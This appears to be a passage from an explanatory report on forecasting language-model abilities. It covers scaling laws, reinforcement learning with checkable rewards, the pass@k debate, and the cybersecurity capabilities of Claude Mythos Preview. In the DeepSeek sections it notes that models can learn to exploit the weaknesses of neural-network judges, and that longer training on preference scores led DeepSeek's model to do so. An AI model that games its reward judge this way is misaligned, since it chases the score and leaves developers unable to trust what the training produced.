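One of their comparisons used Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Each model had about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Llama's loss on right answers to MMLU | Mamba's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages selected for educational value | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| General web pages (C4) | 5.33 | 5.04 |

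The architecture made a difference of 0.1 to 0.3, but the choice of text made a difference of about 3.

In a 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues take this further and treat abilities as depending only on the loss when the training text stays the same. A researcher can then compare two architectures by their losses without predicting any particular ability. They warn that the rule does not hold when the text changes. In a small check on benchmarks that their models could partly solve, the two architectures had similar accuracy at equal loss.

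Models with similar losses don't always have the same abilities. When Zhao and colleagues restarted Qwen2.5 with different random seeds, runs with similar losses on the same text still differed in whether they had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one of the four letters.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues included checkpoints from different seeds, and these lay on the same curves. But each point averages over one or more whole benchmarks, which can hide differences in particular skills. They also measured the loss on right answers, and their curves continued smoothly even on a benchmark where the model never scored above chance. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the wrong answers, so models with equal loss on the right ones can differ in accuracy. The finding is therefore well supported for broad averages but not for every ability.

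When chance decides whether a model learns a skill, a single predicted score can mislead. In the earlier example of runs that scored either 90% or 5%, the average at 300 million parameters was 64.5%, a score that no run would get. A more useful forecast would give both possible scores and their probabilities, but estimating these takes repeated runs, which are usually too expensive for large models.

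### What each method can forecast

The table rates the methods on the four kinds of forecast. The ratings for averages are partly judgement because most of the error figures come from single benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Score on one task | When an absent ability will appear | Untested abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | Good over short distances | Good if small models are already above chance | No | No |
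| Two-stage forecast | Fairly good | Uneven | Only if the threshold in the loss is known | No |
| Fine-tuning small models | No | No | Partly, up to about four times ahead | No |
| Proxy metrics | Promising | Promising, but tested within one training run | Early signs, but no date | No |
| Limits from existing models | Rough upper limit | Rough upper limit, unreliable for mathematics | No | No |

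Every method of forecasting an ability requires someone to choose the task first. The direct law and the two-stage forecast need test scores, fine-tuning needs training examples, and proxy metrics need expert solutions. A forecast of the loss needs none of these, but it shows only that a model will be better at predicting text.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which helps somewhat in forecasting abilities outside the usual tests. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to a few combined factors, three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining computation. A developer could reasonably expect a model trained with much more computation to improve on many tasks that resemble existing benchmarks. But this general trend would not have given anyone a reason to test GPT-2 on French, which its developers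 had tried to remove from its training text.

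## Abilities of models trained in several stages

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained only to predict text. Since about 2024, developers have added a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Because these models are trained on more than one objective, it is harder to tell where an ability came from.

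### Gradient descent on rewards

A program that checks an answer returns 1 or 0, and backpropagation can't pass through it because a right-or-wrong verdict has no useful slope. Reinforcement learning instead changes how probable each answer is. If p(o) is the probability that the model writes answer o, and r(o) is the reward for it, the average reward is the sum of p(o) × r(o) over all possible answers. Since ∇p = p × ∇log p, its gradient is:

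∇(average reward) = average of r(o) × ∇log p(o) over the model's own answers

Developers can estimate this average from a sample of answers. The checker supplies only the number r(o), and backpropagation computes ∇log p(o) as it does in pretraining.

DeepSeek uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage, A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

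Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Gradient descent then lowers the following loss, where G is the number of answers. (The full version adds two safeguards that limit how far the model changes.)

L = −(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ log p(oᵢ)

This is essentially the pretraining loss with two changes: the model has written the text itself, and each text has a weight, which can be negative. For a group of 16 answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weights are:

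| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

Suppose the model gave one token in an answer a probability of 0.1. In pretraining, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score would be −0.9. Here, the slope is −1.56 in a right answer with an advantage of 1.73, which makes the token more probable, and +0.52 in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, which makes it less probable. The method doesn't identify which step made an answer right, so a mistake in a right answer gets the same advantage as a good step. But over many groups, steps that are more common in right answers than in wrong ones tend to become more probable.

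If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This fact is central to much of the dispute about what reinforcement learning can achieve.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran the model's code on test cases. For format, the model had to put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the answers, because models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of such judges.

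The model trained for 10,400 steps. At each step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in all. Its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

The answers also grew steadily longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The reward had no term for length, checking or changing methods. Presumably, answers with these features were right more often, so the updates made them more common. DeepSeek prompted the model to give its reasoning before the answer, but did not specify how long the reasoning should be or what it should contain.

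The score and the length of the answers both rose sharply at step 8,200 because DeepSeek then raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Someone who saw only the graph could have mistaken this jump for an ability appearing by itself.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the model it released for general use, DeepSeek-R1, in four further stages after pretraining:

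1. supervised training on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning
2. reinforcement learning with checkable answers, plus a reward for keeping to one language
3. supervised training on selected answers, together with other material such as writing tasks
4. reinforcement learning that combined checkable answers with scores from neural networks that judged helpfulness and safety

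The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but people preferred the result. In the last stage, DeepSeek used the preference scores for only 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the model to exploit the judge. Some of these objectives conflict, so no single number describes what the finished model was trained to do.

### Success in k attempts

DeepSeek-V3-Base solved some AIME problems before reinforcement learning, so the later training may only have made it more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

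In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.1%.

| Attempts | Base model's average | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
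| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model is more likely to solve both problems if it has many attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In several families of models, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

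With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. The team therefore read the base model's reasoning on the school mathematics problems it solved least often, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Programming problems, where guessing rarely works, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach but doesn't teach them new ones. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its success rate even with many attempts.

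Later studies support parts of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), setting only the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can't contain a method for solving problems, so in these cases the base model must already have had one.

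The model probably loses rare solutions because training seldom reinforces them. In the example, a group of 16 attempts at the second problem has only a 28% chance of containing a right answer. The model therefore learns nothing about that problem from most groups, while updates from other problems keep changing its parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems of this kind.

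These results are good evidence about fairly short training on questions with a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training, or training on tasks where a model acts over many turns, might give a different result.

### Building long solutions from short steps

Improving small steps can make a long task feasible. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this by multiplying the success rates of the steps, as in the earlier example of five-token answers. If training raises a model's success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 16.8%.

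Researchers trained models on single operations in four invented kinds of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models learned to solve some longer problems that they had almost never solved before, and their success was closely related to the product of their success rates on the individual steps. Some other skills got worse.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 0.24% success rate per attempt has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. With enough attempts, the base model would have the ability according to the test that Yue and colleagues used, but not according to someone who needs the answer once and can't check it.

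Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models can form a new skill from old ones through reinforcement learning. They first taught models separate functions, such as f and g, without showing them how to combine the two. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to compute f(g(x)), and what the models learned carried over to other cases.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its models could solve individual arithmetic problems but had to learn to solve three to five in a row, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains if the models had already seen examples with two parts, but produced no improvement if they hadn't.

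*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two studies. Qu recommends measuring, before reinforcement learning, whether the model can do each step separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent. If it can do the steps but never completes a solution, no answer earns a reward, and the training may fail. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some could do every step reliably and still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but a modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start learning. The two studies may therefore disagree because they started from different models, although nobody has tested those models in this way.

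In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning can build new methods. They pretrained a transformer on the rules of an invented system for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c", and another "bc" to become "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was right. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

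On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training steps, and the model then reused them on other problems. The researchers had written all the rules and the pretraining text, so they knew the text did not contain these shortcuts.

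A second experiment gave a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that it had never needed during training, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

The base model failed partly because of the length limit. With more room, it might have solved some of the same problems one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning clearly added a shorter method, but this doesn't quite show that it let the model solve problems the base model couldn't have solved even with more room.

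Models also seem limited in what they can do by combining skills they have learned. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features in ways it hadn't practised, up from almost none. But it still solved almost none of the problems that required a new kind of insight, such as finding paths that repeat perfectly.

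### How many successes the training needs

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a success can be before reinforcement learning stops working. They trained small models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining text showed anyone switching tools in time, then rewarded the models for solving the puzzles.

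When switching was rare, runs tended to learn everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The outcome depended mainly on the number of groups that could be expected to contain at least one successful switch, which the researchers could calculate from the base model before training began:

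| Expected successful groups | Chance that the run learns to switch |
|---|---|
| about 10 | 10% |
| about 35 | 50% |
| about 80 | 90% |

If switching succeeded in one attempt in 2,000, a group of 16 attempts would have a 0.8% chance of containing a success. A run with 6,400 groups would have about 51 such groups on average.

The count also explains an ability that seemed impossible to learn. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch with the usual amount of training. The researchers then trained 20 runs for four or eight times as long. Based on the count, 15.1 of them were expected to succeed, and 15 did. The ability appeared abruptly in each successful run, and partly by chance, but the odds of success were still predictable.

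The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, and changes to the optimiser or model size moved the threshold. The figure of 35 is therefore unlikely to apply to a frontier model. A developer could still use the same approach by estimating how often a base model succeeds at a task and multiplying that rate by the planned number of groups.

### Tasks that take many turns

The comparison with base models is different for agents, which use tools, see the results and decide what to do next. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, and that the gap widened. Supervised training on the same material had the opposite effect.

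Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that the trained agents stayed ahead, and investigated why. They compared the next actions that the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B chose in the same situations. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a navigation game, but in about two thirds of situations that followed a mistake. When both versions continued from the same mistake in the programming task, the trained one succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%.

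The trained agents had therefore become better at recovering from errors, but not at performing a typical step. Recovery helps only if the agent has enough turns left, and the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers allowed fewer turns. Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, in which each step becomes more reliable. Either change can make a long task feasible.

### Claude Mythos Preview

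Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its ability to attack software. This ability consists of finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker could use, and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test used a simplified copy of part of the browser without some of its usual defences, so these were not 181 ways to attack a normal user.

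A second test, with finer scoring, had the models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded each crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and ten at level 5. Crashes at the two lowest levels slightly more than doubled, so, as with arithmetic, the improvement looks much sharper if only complete successes are counted.

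Others also found a real advance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

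Most of those benchmarks measure exploits. Epoch AI, a research group, is less sure that the model was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose steeply after the release, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Its clearest advantages in finding vulnerabilities were that it generally raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

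### General gains or direct training

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that the abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because moderate gains on each step of an exploit could multiply into a large gain on the whole task, and better recovery from mistakes would add to that gain. A model that is good at repairing software also has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

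A rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on security tasks. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because checking whether an attack has worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had tools for training models on programming tasks and could have adapted them. More pretraining usually brings broad, moderate gains, so an unusually large gain in one area could be a sign of targeted training. But nobody outside the company has direct evidence for this explanation, and long tasks can produce a large gain in one area without targeted training.

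The two accounts may also overlap. Suppose Anthropic had rewarded the model for finding and repairing security flaws, but never for attacking anything. One person might say that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, while another might say that it had trained the model in nearly the same skill.

Outsiders would need to know which tasks Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, and how well the model did before and after each stage, to decide between the explanations. The best test would be to train a second copy of the model without any security tasks. Carlini and colleagues provide none of this. Their statement is some evidence, because Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but other researchers can't check it.

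### Untargeted, emergent or unforecast

The case looks different under each of the three meanings of "unexpected". The ability to write exploits was untargeted if Anthropic's account is right, but targeted if the company rewarded successful attacks. If the company rewarded only repairs, the ability was untargeted in the strict sense, but its improvement would hardly be surprising.

The published results don't show that the ability was emergent, meaning absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, so its ability was very weak but not absent. More importantly, the two models may also differ in training text and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Showing an effect of scale would require a series of models of different sizes that had gone through the same stages.

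The model reached this level earlier than the trend predicted, although improvement in this direction was expected. At the earlier rate of progress, models would have reached it around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. But Epoch AI calculated this two months after the release, partly from harder benchmarks that had only recently appeared. Scores on many older benchmarks were already close to the maximum, so a forecaster relying on them could have misjudged the size of the gap. Carlini and colleagues don't say what Anthropic had predicted before it trained the model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ability was unforecast in the strict sense.
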